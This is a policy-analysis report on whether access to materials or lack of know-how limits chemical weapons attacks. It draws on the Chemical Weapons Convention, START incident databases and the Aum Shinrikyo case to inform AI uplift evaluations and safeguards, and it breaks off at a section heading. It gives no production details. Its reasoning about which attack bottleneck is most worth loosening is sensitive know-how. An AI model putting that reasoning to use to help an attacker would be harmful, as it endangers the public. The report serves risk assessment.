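# Materials or know-how: what limits chemical weapons attacks, and what that means for AI evaluations and safeguards

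## Chemical agents, controls and what a bottleneck is

Chemical terrorism is the use of poisonous chemicals by people outside government to kill, injure or frighten others for an ideological end. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of US strategy, few terrorists use anything other than guns and explosives, but among those who do, chemicals are more common than biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The subject drew wide attention after March 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Since then, analysts have disagreed about why chemical attacks are so rare and why most do little damage.

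Part of the answer is motive, since most violent groups do not want this kind of weapon. Analysts disagree about what stops those who do. Some think the obstacle is materials, because the ingredients are hard to get and trying to get them attracts attention. Others think it is know-how, and that a person who had all the materials would still fail. This disagreement was already visible in 1995. Smith (1995), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism*, looked to treaty law and controls on production. Meryl Nass, an emergency physician writing in the same set of commentaries, called the technology "relatively simple" and thought that even the tightest controls would fall short. Four years later, Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, criticized the habit of treating these weapons as cheap and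 easy. Zanders, who then ran the chemical and biological warfare project at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that terrorists could acquire them but faced "enormous obstacles".

Whether materials or know-how limits chemical weapons attacks now also matters for judging the risk from AI models. A model that answers questions supplies knowledge, but its user still has to find the chemicals. A better source of know-how is a serious concern if lack of know-how stops most attempts, but it may matter much less if lack of materials does. Whether that inference holds depends on what "stops" means, which is less obvious than it looks.

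### Warfare agents, industrial chemicals and precursors

A chemical warfare agent is a toxic chemical that armed forces developed or selected as a weapon. Armies examined a huge number of poisons during the twentieth century, but by Zanders's count they used or stockpiled only about 70. Fewer still became standard, because a chemical had to be very poisonous, keep in storage, survive use and be safe enough for soldiers to handle. Nerve agents such as sarin, which block an enzyme the nervous system needs, are the best-known group that met these requirements. After the Second World War, governments kept the last stages of production in facilities they owned or controlled, so few people outside state programmes had access to the technology.

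A toxic industrial chemical is a poisonous chemical that companies make and trade for industrial use. Such chemicals are common, and the National Academies cite an assessment by Casillas and colleagues that their availability makes terrorist use more likely, because they are less tightly controlled than warfare agents.

The two categories overlap. Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War and is also one of the most widely traded industrial chemicals, and the National Academies list it under both headings. The categories reflect a chemical's history and its place in commerce, which affect what an attacker has to do. Someone who wants to misuse an industrial chemical doesn't have to make it, only obtain and release it. Someone who wants a nerve agent must either make it, which takes skill as well as ingredients, or obtain it from a state. "Chemical attack" therefore covers projects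 with different obstacles, and a claim about what limits one may be false of another.

Zanders points out that armies chose their chemical agents for military missions and made compromises that suited their own needs. A terrorist group planning a murder or an act of sabotage has no immediate reason to want the same agents, and would gain little from the technical difficulty of making and using them. When Zanders was writing, Aum Shinrikyo was the only organisation known to have attempted this on a large scale.

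A precursor is a chemical from which a chemist makes another chemical. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out, defines the term broadly, as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method. Many precursors are "dual-use", meaning that they also have peaceful uses. In this report, acquisition means obtaining the materials and equipment that a project needs. Someone who plans to make an agent needs precursors and apparatus, and someone who plans to misuse an industrial poison needs the finished poison.

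### What the Chemical Weapons Convention covers

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, possessing and using chemical weapons. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. In Article I, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations*, each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do any of these things, or to help or encourage anyone else to do them. *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), also mentions duties to destroy chemical weapons capability and encourage peaceful uses of chemistry. Because the treaty aims to encourage peaceful uses, it cannot simply shut off access to chemicals.

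Governments use three lists, called the Schedules, to determine which chemicals to declare and open to inspection. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each list. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or closely resemble such chemicals, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities, though some have served as weapons. All three lists include precursors. Chemicals with more legitimate trade generally face looser controls.

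The Schedules are a tool for inspectors, and the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose. Every toxic chemical or precursor counts as one unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. There are four such purposes: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose, so a peaceful purpose does not justify a stock too large for it. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency.

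Lawyers call the purpose rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on Zanders's blog, applies it to chlorine. No Schedule lists chlorine, and the world produces and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. Chlorine in a water works or a factory is outside the definition, but it becomes a chemical weapon once someone releases it to hurt people. The rule also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written.

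The treaty binds states, but it reaches terrorist cells and lone individuals through national law, because members must make it a crime for anyone under their jurisdiction to produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Smith considered this one of the treaty's main contributions against terrorism, and pointed out that Japan had no law against producing such weapons before the Tokyo attack. A law against production gives police grounds to intervene while a group is still preparing. The treaty therefore makes some materials harder to obtain and preparations harder to hide, but it does much less to limit what people know. How well the controls on materials work in practice is discussed later.

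### Explicit and tacit knowledge

"Know-how" includes both explicit and tacit knowledge, which differ greatly in how easily people can pass them on. Explicit knowledge can be written down, as in a formula, a safety rule or a journal article. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that is hard to convey in writing. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the usual example is riding a bicycle.

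Researchers disagree about why the skill is hard to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that physics can in principle explain bicycle-riding completely, but that people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while they ride. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the variables in a skill interact so continuously that nobody could write it down even in principle. On either account, a person can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading a book. The difference might matter for machines, because a patient enough teacher could still convey knowledge that is only too long for people to spell out.

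Collins also divided tacit knowledge into three types. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a capstone paper at Tsinghua University, bases a scale of attackers' expertise on them. Weak tacit knowledge is what experts could write down but don't, whether from secrecy, from habit or because they don't realize a newcomer would need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the hands and senses. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by working among its members. An AI model that answers questions well could supply the weak type most easily, because that knowledge only needs to be put into words.

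Zhang borrows a second scale from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes. Novices have a general education and no specific skill. Sub-experts have advanced theory in a relevant discipline but no practical experience with weapons. Experts have both. Sub-experts matter most to the dispute over materials and know-how, because they may know nearly everything in the literature and still fail. If that happens often, far fewer people could act on the right papers than have read them.

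Zhang reports that Ouagrham-Gormley treats tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons development. There is evidence for this view, but much of the argument concerns biology. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, call the concept "somewhat slippery" and complain that discussions of biological weapons often marginalize it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI in the life sciences, names limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but also cites a later analysis contending that these barriers are overstated. Growing an organism and running a chemical reaction take different skills, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other. *Past as Prologue?* (Revill, 2017), a study of what leads non-state groups to adopt chemical and biological weapons, says that the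 expertise needed for mass-casualty attacks is a particularly acute problem for biological weapons.

The border between the two kinds of knowledge also moves. When the concern was the internet, Revill cautioned that "data is not information, and information is not knowledge", with tacit knowledge a further step beyond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that general-purpose AI can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and that models able to handle video and sound can offer tailored troubleshooting in real time. The phrase "some kinds" leaves open whether these are the kinds whose absence makes an attempt fail.

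### The chain model

In this report, a bottleneck is the requirement whose easing would most increase the chance that an attempt succeeds. The bottleneck depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve. Revill quotes Julian Perry Robinson, a long-standing scholar of chemical weapons, as saying that technical difficulty rises as a designer seeks a larger and more certain effect over an area. A bottleneck for a mass-casualty attack may therefore be no obstacle to a crude one. The bottleneck also depends on how much each requirement is eased, and most of the confusion in this debate comes from not specifying the amount.

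People who test AI models for dangerous knowledge often describe an attack as a series of steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers specify these steps, which it calls a "threat chain", before they begin. It presents a method for measuring how much a model adds to a low-skilled person's chances (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Its chain for chemical and biological attacks runs from choosing an agent and a target, through acquisition and production, to the attack itself. In 1999, Zanders similarly described a group that faces many thresholds and gives up other opportunities to cross each one.

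The simplest version has four links. Let M be the chance that the actor obtains the materials, K the chance that the actor's know-how is good enough, C the chance that the project stays concealed until the end, and D the chance that delivery works. If the attempt needs all four, and luck with one link has no bearing on luck with another, the chance of success is their product:

P = M × K × C × D

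If M = 0.1, K = 0.4, C = 0.5 and D = 0.5, the product is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one attempt in a hundred. These values, like every other number in the rest of this section, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

Materials have the lowest of the four values, but that alone doesn't make them the bottleneck. If some kind of help doubled K from 0.4 to 0.8, the result would also double, to 0.02. Doubling M would have the same effect, because the four values are multiplied together.

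The low value of M does matter for headroom, meaning how far a link could still improve. Perfect materials (M = 1) would raise the result tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, while perfect know-how (K = 1) would raise it only 2.5 times, to 0.025. But headroom matters only to someone who can use it. Suppose help can raise M only from 0.1 to 0.11, which lifts the result to 0.011. Raising K by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.44, would have the same effect, so help with know-how does better if it lifts K above 0.44. In that case, with these invented numbers, know-how is the better place to intervene, even though materials are four times as scarce.

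This matters for AI because a model can be dangerous without loosening the tightest constraint, as long as it can loosen another one a lot. The same arithmetic supports keeping the existing controls. If controls are what hold M down at 0.1, abandoning them and letting M rise to 0.5 would multiply the result by five, which is a larger increase than perfect know-how could produce.

### Where the chain model misleads

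When analysts estimate the chance of an attack by multiplying the chances of each step, the result depends on how many steps they list. Four steps with an even chance each give 0.0625. Dividing the same project into eight steps, again with an even chance each, gives about 0.004, which is sixteen times lower without any new evidence. Finer steps should have higher chances, but people who fill in the values by feel often forget this, so long chains tend to make attacks look less likely than they are.

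A group with six months can also repeat a step that went wrong, while someone acting on impulse cannot. Two independent tries at the know-how link, each with a 0.4 chance of success, give a combined chance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. This raises the overall result from 0.01 to 0.016 with no change in anyone's ability. Zhang's scale of attackers has separate headings for time horizon, money, organisation and the facilities an actor already controls, and each of these would shift some of the four values. The bottleneck therefore depends on the kind of actor and the kind of attack, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for all terrorists.

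The assumption that the links are independent is the most doubtful part. A skilled chemist probably finds alternatives when one material is unobtainable, and probably makes fewer mistakes that neighbours notice. If help with know-how doubles K to 0.8 and also raises C from 0.5 to 0.6, the result is 0.024 instead of 0.02. Such help can also lower C, because a novice who gets far enough to start laboratory work has more to hide than one who gives up after reading.

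### The weakest-link model

Under a different assumption the chance of success is simply the lowest of the four values:

P = the smallest of M, K, C and D

With the same invented figures, this gives 0.1. Doubling K, or even having perfect know-how, doesn't change the result, and only better materials raise it. The table compares the two models.

| Change (all values invented) | Chain model | Weakest-link model |
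|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Know-how from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Know-how from 0.4 to 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Materials from 0.1 to 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Materials from 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The bottom row shows that a bottleneck can change. Once materials pass 0.4, know-how becomes the weakest link, and better know-how would then make a difference.

The weakest-link model is exact when strong groups are strong at everything. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 10 obtain the materials, 40 have the know-how, 50 stay hidden and 50 could deliver the agent. If the 10 with materials also pass the other three tests, 10 attempts succeed, which is the lowest of the four numbers. Teaching chemistry to the 60 without know-how would then add no successes, because none of them has the materials.

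Now suppose that the totals are the same, but the 10 attempts with materials all belong to people without the know-how, such as someone whose job gives access to chemicals but who was never trained to do much with them. Nobody succeeds. If those 10 can also manage concealment and delivery, teaching them the know-how raises the total from none to 10. Neither of the two models captures this case. The overall rates for materials and know-how are the same in both stories, so we couldn't distinguish them by surveying how scarce each one is. We would need evidence about actual cases to learn whether the people who have the materials also have the skill.

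### Switching, and how easy it looks

Both models follow one actor with one plan, but real actors have alternatives. According to the National Academies, before any chemical plot begins, an actor chooses whether to innovate, then whether to use an unconventional weapon, and then which one. An easier option is available at every stage. Revill finds that terrorist groups have mostly taken the simplest path to their goals, and cites Europol's 2016 review of terrorism in the European Union, which attributed the preference for firearms and explosives to their availability, simplicity and effectiveness.

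A control that leads an actor to switch to another agent can still reduce expected harm, but by less than if the actor did not switch. Suppose an actor can either try for a warfare agent, with a 0.01 chance of success and a harm score of 100 if it works, or misuse an industrial chemical, with a 0.2 chance and a harm score of 2. The expected harm is 1 for the warfare agent and 0.4 for the industrial chemical, so an actor who wants to do the most damage picks the warfare agent. A control then cuts that plan's chance of success to 0.002. Expected harm would fall to 0.2 if the actor kept trying for the warfare agent, but the actor switches to the industrial chemical, so it falls only to 0.4. Successful attacks become far more frequent even though expected harm is lower, so the control would look like a failure to anyone who counted only incidents.

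Some people will not switch to other weapons because they want to use chemicals. The National Academies give rough, order-of-magnitude ratings to the factors that lead terrorists to choose chemical weapons over other unconventional ones. Leaders' personal fascination with chemicals and ideologies that specifically involve such weapons get the highest rating. The perceived availability of chemicals gets a middling rating, above a background in chemistry among leaders or operatives, which gets the lowest positive rating.

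Perceived ease affects how many people try, which the chance of success per attempt doesn't measure. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds, so 100 attempts with a chance of 0.01 each give an expected 1 success. If a rumour that the work has become easy draws in another 100 equally able people, the expected number rises to 2, though nobody's ability has changed. The newcomers would probably be less able. If each had a 0.002 chance of success, they would add 0.2, for a total of 1.2, along with many more failed attempts, each of which can still hurt people or give the police a lead.

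There is some evidence that such talk has an effect. Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, found that people adopt an innovation more slowly the more complex they think it is, and Revill applies this finding to weapons. Revill also reports a remark attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second in command of al-Qaeda, that the group became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying in public how cheap they were to produce.

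## Read the record of past incidents

The National Academies take most of their figures on chemical terrorism from two databases, one of incidents and one of people, that researchers built at START, a University of Maryland centre whose full name is the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism. The databases offer a first check on the chain and weakest-link models because they cover hundreds of attempts, including many that failed.

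### How START built the databases

According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, most earlier writing on CBRN terrorism was theory based on a few famous events. Existing datasets covered too little, and most gave every source equal weight.

START's own incident database is called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. It covers deliberate violence, whether planned, threatened or carried out, by people acting independently of a government and at least partly for ideological reasons. It leaves out purely criminal poisonings, such as those of business rivals, but includes plots in which nobody released anything.

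All the material comes from public sources such as newspapers, government reports and court records. *Speaking Truth to Sources* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2016) describes a method for dealing with their errors. An analyst rates each source's credibility, meaning the likelihood that another competent and disinterested source would report the same thing. The analyst then combines those ratings into a level of confidence in the event as a whole, and flags details on which sources disagree, such as the number of victims. Anyone using the data can then drop the doubtful cases and check whether a result still holds.

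Death tolls can vary greatly depending on which incidents are counted. The National Academies estimate that terrorists using chemicals killed at least 150 people between 1990 and 2020, and possibly more than 900. The low figure leaves out doubtful reports, such as a 1996 attack by the Khmer Rouge in which 200 people reportedly died, and some attacks that may have been insurgency rather than terrorism.

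The second database, the Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries Database (CABNSAD), has one entry per person. It came out of *Profiling the CB Adversary*, a START project for the US Department of Homeland Security on the psychology of people who use such weapons. It covers every user or attempted user whom the researchers could identify, criminals as well as terrorists, so it leaves out unidentified attackers.

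Since 2021, START has revised both databases and renamed them the Event Database and the Actor Database. This report uses the older names for the versions the National Academies used.

### Many attempts, few deaths

POICN contains about 400 incidents from 1990 to 2020 in which ideologically motivated people pursued chemical weapons, roughly 76% of all its CBRN incidents. The count excludes 11 cases of vaguer interest that never became a defined plot. In about half of the 400 incidents, the perpetrators used the weapons. At least 90 of these roughly 200 uses involved toxic industrial chemicals, and the true number may be higher because the agent is unknown in about a third of POICN's chemical events.

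Most of these attacks did little harm. START could confirm deaths in only about 12% of uses (around 24 attacks in 31 years) and injuries in about 40%. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators, including Aum Shinrikyo, caused most of the casualties. The National Academies' Finding 2-1 describes a threat made up of many lower-consequence attacks and possibly an occasional large one that could cause mass casualties.

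*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) gives later counts from the Event Database. The database's public version, on START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, dates from 31 December 2024. Binder's totals cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but 83.5% of the attacks used a chemical.

| | POICN, chemical only, 1990–2020 | Event Database, all CBRN, 1990–2024 |
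|---|---|---|
| Events | about 400 | 593 |
| Attacks | about 200 | 284, including attempts |
| Attacks with deaths | about 12% | 65 (23%) |
| Attacks with injuries | about 40% | 159 (56%) |
| People killed | 150 to over 900 | at least 546 |
| People injured | 2,400 to about 6,600 | at least 5,845 |

Binder's report gives the share of fatal attacks as 31.3%, but 65 out of 284 is 23%. Even 23% is nearly double the older figure. New attacks can't explain much of the difference, since no year after 2017 had more than ten events of any kind, and only 28 of the 284 attacks were biological. START's coders probably accepted reports in one count that they had treated as unconfirmed in the other. The share of attacks that kill is uncertain by a factor of about two, although a large majority killed nobody in both counts.

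Binder also shows that at least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. Since about 2000 the yearly number of events has generally fallen, and every attack recorded since 2021 was in Ukraine or Russia. Insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work than terrorist groups, so they may face different limits than a cell hiding in a peaceful city.

### What the attacks imply about bottlenecks

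If "success" means only that the attacker released or administered some chemical, about half of the recorded incidents succeeded, so P is about 0.5. In the chain model, each of the four values (materials, know-how, concealment and delivery) must then be at least 0.5, because the other three can't be above 1. The weakest-link model gives the same minimum. So neither materials nor know-how stopped most of the low-level attempts on record.

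This is much weaker evidence about warfare agents, because attacks with industrial chemicals don't show whether the attackers could have made such agents. They may have used industrial chemicals because they couldn't produce an agent, or because they didn't need to.

Santos and colleagues, whom the National Academies cite, analyzed another START collection, the Global Terrorism Database. They counted 292 chemical attacks between 1970 and 2015 and found that attacks with industrial chemicals were significantly less lethal than those with nerve agents. Few attackers used nerve agents, which is equally consistent with a shortage of skill and a shortage of ingredients.

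Some attackers want to frighten people or close a building, so an attack without deaths is not always a failed attempt at mass murder. In Binder's count, all 22 anti-abortion events and 8 of the 11 events by animal rights activists were attacks, but it would be odd to infer that these movements had unusual technical ability.

START marks some events as of "heightened interest" to people concerned about mass casualties, and at least half of the 400 chemical incidents qualify. An event can qualify because it caused five casualties, involved a warfare agent, or used an at least moderately sophisticated weapon. The first criterion is a result, and the second may reflect only an aspiration. The label therefore doesn't separate people who tried to kill many and failed from people who never tried.

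### The plots nobody recorded

The figure of one half is probably too high, because unsuccessful plots are easier to miss. Ackerman and Pinson cite research that found news media are less likely to report foiled plots, and an older study's argument that violent events above a certain size get reported regardless. If both are right, the databases contain nearly all the worst attacks and an unknown fraction of the failures.

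The National Academies' figures show some sign of this. START couldn't identify a perpetrator in 76 of the chemical incidents, and 58 of those involved the use of a chemical. An attack can leave victims even when nobody catches the attacker, but a plot that its author quietly drops usually leaves no evidence. Excluding those 76, about 142 of 324 incidents (44%) reached use.

Nobody knows how many plots are missing from the record, but suppose, for illustration, that three more went unrecorded for each of the 200 recorded incidents that fell short of use. There would then be 1,000 attempts and 200 uses, a rate of 20%. The minimum success rate for each link would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, so materials or know-how could be stopping most attempts.

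Even the recorded failures are hard to interpret. If the police arrest someone who has bought chemicals but made nothing, we can't tell whether the plan would have worked. Plots that the plotters gave up are more informative, and Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. But the Event Database has only 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, about 5% of all events. In 12 of those, the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. A cell in Sydney in 2017 switched from a chemical plan to a bomb and back again before the police stopped it. Binder thinks many successful bombers may also have considered a CBRN weapon first, though this hasn't been shown. Those decisions would be excellent evidence about bottlenecks if anyone had recorded the reasons for them.

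Governments also affect the count. Ackerman and Pinson warn that some hide terrorism to protect their legitimacy, while others inflate it to justify pursuing their enemies. Binder notes that 22 of the 24 events the Chinese government reported for 1990 to 2024 were by a single group in 1998. The National Academies' table lists 21 incidents, all of them uses, by the East Turkistan Liberation Organization, which is probably the same group. If so, about a tenth of all recorded chemical uses come from one government's account of one year.

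### Two hundred attacks by a few groups

Five organisations (the Islamic State, the East Turkistan Liberation Organization, the Taliban, Aum Shinrikyo and the Khmer Rouge) account for 100 of the roughly 200 uses. Once a group has found a source of chemicals and a way of using them, it can repeat the attack many times, so its later attacks add little evidence about whether terrorists can get materials.

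Counting perpetrators instead of incidents gives a lower success rate. Of the 134 identified organisations, cells and individuals that the National Academies lists as having taken an interest in chemical weapons, 42 (31%) used them. According to the study, most perpetrators obtained an agent and made a weapon of some sort, which suggests that many did so without carrying out an attack.

Even fewer perpetrators, under a dozen, did serious harm. Ordinary statistical comparison can't do much with so few cases. A single unusual organisation can change any average, and because the same few groups had several advantages at once, it is hard to separate the effect of money from that of skill or territory.

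### Training and success

CABNSAD should be the better source on know-how because its entries are people. The National Academies count 398 individuals in it who had some part in chemical incidents. START could find the field of study for only 58 perpetrators. Nine of those 58, about 16%, had trained in chemistry or a related subject such as pharmacology. Fourteen had a background in medicine and 11 in the social sciences and humanities.

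Most of the people whose training START could trace were not chemists, but 16 percent is probably far more than chemists' share of the general population. That might suggest that training in chemistry makes an attempt more likely. However, a reporter may be more likely to mention a suspect's chemistry degree than a business degree. The 340 people whose training START couldn't trace could also move the figure a long way in either direction.

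Data on education have the same problem. Among the people in CABNSAD whose education START knew, 71.6% had an undergraduate or postgraduate education, and START inferred that they were probably better educated than the general population. In the newer Actor Database, which also covers radiological cases, education is unknown for 393 of 541 people. Of the other 148, 105 (71%) had at least some university education. The true share for all 541 could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the unknowns had been to university, to 92%, if all of them had. Binder explains that newspapers depend on officials who rarely give full biographies of the accused, and that the most detailed court documents are often closed to researchers.

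Better-educated perpetrators were more likely to use their agents successfully, which seems to favour know-how as the limiting factor. Those with a college education also caused far more injuries. These results pool chemical and biological cases, and only 87 of the 486 perpetrators pursued biological weapons alone. The National Academies suspect that many of the findings would hold for chemical cases, but say that confirming this would require running the analysis.

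Even if the finding holds, education brings more than knowledge. It can lead to a job with access to chemicals, to money, or to a position in which an unusual purchase attracts no attention. Suppose 100 graduates and 100 other people each attempt an attack. Fifty of the graduates have jobs that give them access to a poison, but only 10 of the others do. Everyone with access has a 0.6 chance of success, whatever they studied, and nobody without access succeeds. We would then expect 30 graduates and 6 of the others to succeed. The graduates do five times as well, although their knowledge makes no difference.

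Successful perpetrators in the same pool also tended to be older and to have worked with their agents for longer. Older people have had more time to get a degree, and people who persist have had more chances to correct mistakes, so age and persistence could account for part of the apparent effect of schooling. A degree is also a poor measure of tacit knowledge.

Other evidence suggests that education is not the deciding factor. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose attacks each killed five or more people, 203 in all. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder judges that the others probably did not. These cases are relevant to ideological attacks because, in Binder's assessment, most criminal and most ideological attackers have similarly low technical abilities. Binder also found a relatively high level of insider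 involvement in the criminal cases, including people who used their access at work to harm others. For such people, materials were not the obstacle, and a deadly attack didn't require much formal training either.

Education may not affect who pursues chemical or biological weapons. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, describes a study in which Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared CABNSAD with START's data on violent extremists in the United States. Older extremists, students and people without jobs were more likely to pursue these weapons, but the study found no evidence that education made a difference. The high level of schooling in CABNSAD may therefore be typical of extremists in general, or of those whose lives reporters write about.

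To separate the effect of skill from that of access, a researcher would have to compare people who had the same materials but different training, or the reverse, and find out why each attempt ended as it did. START's researchers used only published sources and interviewed nobody. Binder recommends more case studies of individual plots.

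## Examine Aum Shinrikyo

The Aum Shinrikyo case provides detail that incident databases lack. The Japanese sect had money, trained scientists and several years in which the police largely left it alone. If a shortage of materials stops most groups, Aum should have done well. It partly succeeded, becoming the first terrorist organisation to use a chemical warfare agent and killing people with it, but it killed far fewer than its leaders were prepared to kill. Analysts have blamed poor skill, poor organisation and the cult's own beliefs, and much of the evidence fits more than one of these explanations.

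### A rich cult that the police left alone

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987. The most detailed early account of its finances is *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a statement that staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote seven months after the Tokyo attack. According to the statement, Aum's net worth grew from less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) in 1989 to more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) by March 1995. Much of the money came from followers. Zanders notes that novices signed over their property, including companies, as part of their initiation.

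The staff estimate that Aum had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with about three times as many in Russia as in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the Japanese membership at about 10,000 in 1995. On either estimate, Aum was much larger than an ordinary terrorist cell.

The staff heard repeatedly that Aum changed in August 1989, when the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation. The cult gained large tax breaks, and the law barred officials from investigating its "religious activities or doctrine", which people took to cover almost everything a religious group did. Japan had passed that law in 1947, under strong American influence, in reaction to the old imperial government's treatment of religious groups. Police could still investigate crimes, but they rarely wanted to.

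Three months after the recognition, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the cult's opponents, along with his wife and one-year-old son. No arrests followed, and the staff were told that this emboldened the cult. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. Asahara won about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes, fewer than Aum had followers. Both the staff and Bleek treat this humiliation as the point when the cult, which had expected to survive the apocalypse, began trying to cause it.

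Aum recruited promising young scientists from Japan's leading institutes. In Russia, according to press reports that the staff cite, its application form listed 24 fields of study for applicants to choose from, with physics, chemistry and biology at the top.

Aum also bought equipment and chemicals in several countries. An American company dropped one sale after becoming suspicious and contacting the export licensing authorities. In September 1993 Australian customs officers searched Asahara's travelling party, which had brought a great deal of excess baggage, and seized its chemicals. Two members paid fines of about $1,750 each. The cult then bought replacements inside Australia, at one point spending more than $800 on a flight to collect chemicals that cost $136. Australia soon refused Asahara and other members new visas, but two more followers got in and stayed until the following April.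 These obstacles delayed Aum somewhat and raised its costs, but it had enough money and time to continue.

The authorities also missed warnings. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from a cult building, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack, according to Bleek. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Japanese newspapers were linking the cult to sarin before March 1995. A senior American law enforcement official said of the cult to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen".

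In the chain model, both materials and concealment had high values for Aum. The cult stayed concealed more because a law and a police culture protected it than because of its own skill, and another group could not count on that protection.

### Three releases in a year

Zanders counts three deliberate releases of sarin. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, Soka Gakkai, but its equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the people operating it. On 27 June 1994 a team attacked a neighbourhood in the town of Matsumoto that was home to three judges expected to rule against Aum in a land dispute. The attack killed seven people and injured 600 by Zanders's count, or over 500 according to the Timeline. The judges survived with fairly minor injuries. The cult's science chief had overslept, which forced last-minute changes to the plan, and the team panicked and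 fled when its equipment had problems.

The third release was on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. This report uses Zanders's figures of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Zanders expects most victims of such an attack to have had only brief or low-level exposure, so the injury figure does not mean that 5,500 people came close to dying.

Aum attacked the subway to distract police who were about to raid the cult's buildings. The expected raid determined the date, whether or not the chemists were ready, so the attack is a poor measure of the best they could do.

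Whether these attacks succeeded depends on the standard. All three succeeded if any release counts, as it does in the incident databases, but none achieved the cult's immediate aims. The rival leader and the judges survived, and the police still acted against the cult, arresting about 400 members by October 1995. The same group's chance of success in the same year could therefore be put at one or at zero.

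### The assimilation model

Zanders explains results like these with his assimilation model, which he first developed to study states' chemical and biological weapons programmes. Assimilation is the process by which a new weapon becomes a normal part of how a state plans to fight. It requires the state to reconcile its political and military aims with each other, within the limits of what it can afford and make. Politicians and military planners make their decisions separately, and a decision by either group can help or block the other's progress.

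A proposed weapon must pass many thresholds, some technical and others involving money, law or public opinion. To pass each one, its supporters use money or political capital that they could have used for something else. These opportunity costs also change the weapon. Zanders defines the gap between the weapon its supporters first imagined and the one they end up with as the sum of these costs. If the total is too high, the programme fails. It can also end at any stage because leaders change their minds.

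The height of each threshold depends largely on the group's material base, which includes land, money and members as well as education, technical skill and the level of development of the surrounding society. A state that lacks something can develop it at home or import it, and importing is often quicker.

Terrorist groups face the same kinds of thresholds as states, but some are lower and others higher. They usually have no separate military planners, so the leaders decide everything. Moral and legal thresholds can disappear in a religious group that sees outsiders as fit to die. Zanders argues that success may then depend entirely on the material base. Getting expert help is harder, because a group that works in total secrecy has to recruit a specialist and convince that person that its cause is just, while a state can hire a foreign specialist for a few months to solve one problem.

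The chain model gives each link a fixed value, whereas in Zanders's model leaders choose what resources to commit, and committing them at one threshold can raise another. Zanders's model fits real organisations better but is harder to test. He calls it a heuristic device and offers no way to measure the height of a threshold, so almost anything that goes wrong can be described afterwards as a cost. The model helps sort out what happened at Aum, but it can't by itself show which cost mattered most.

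### What the programme cost Aum

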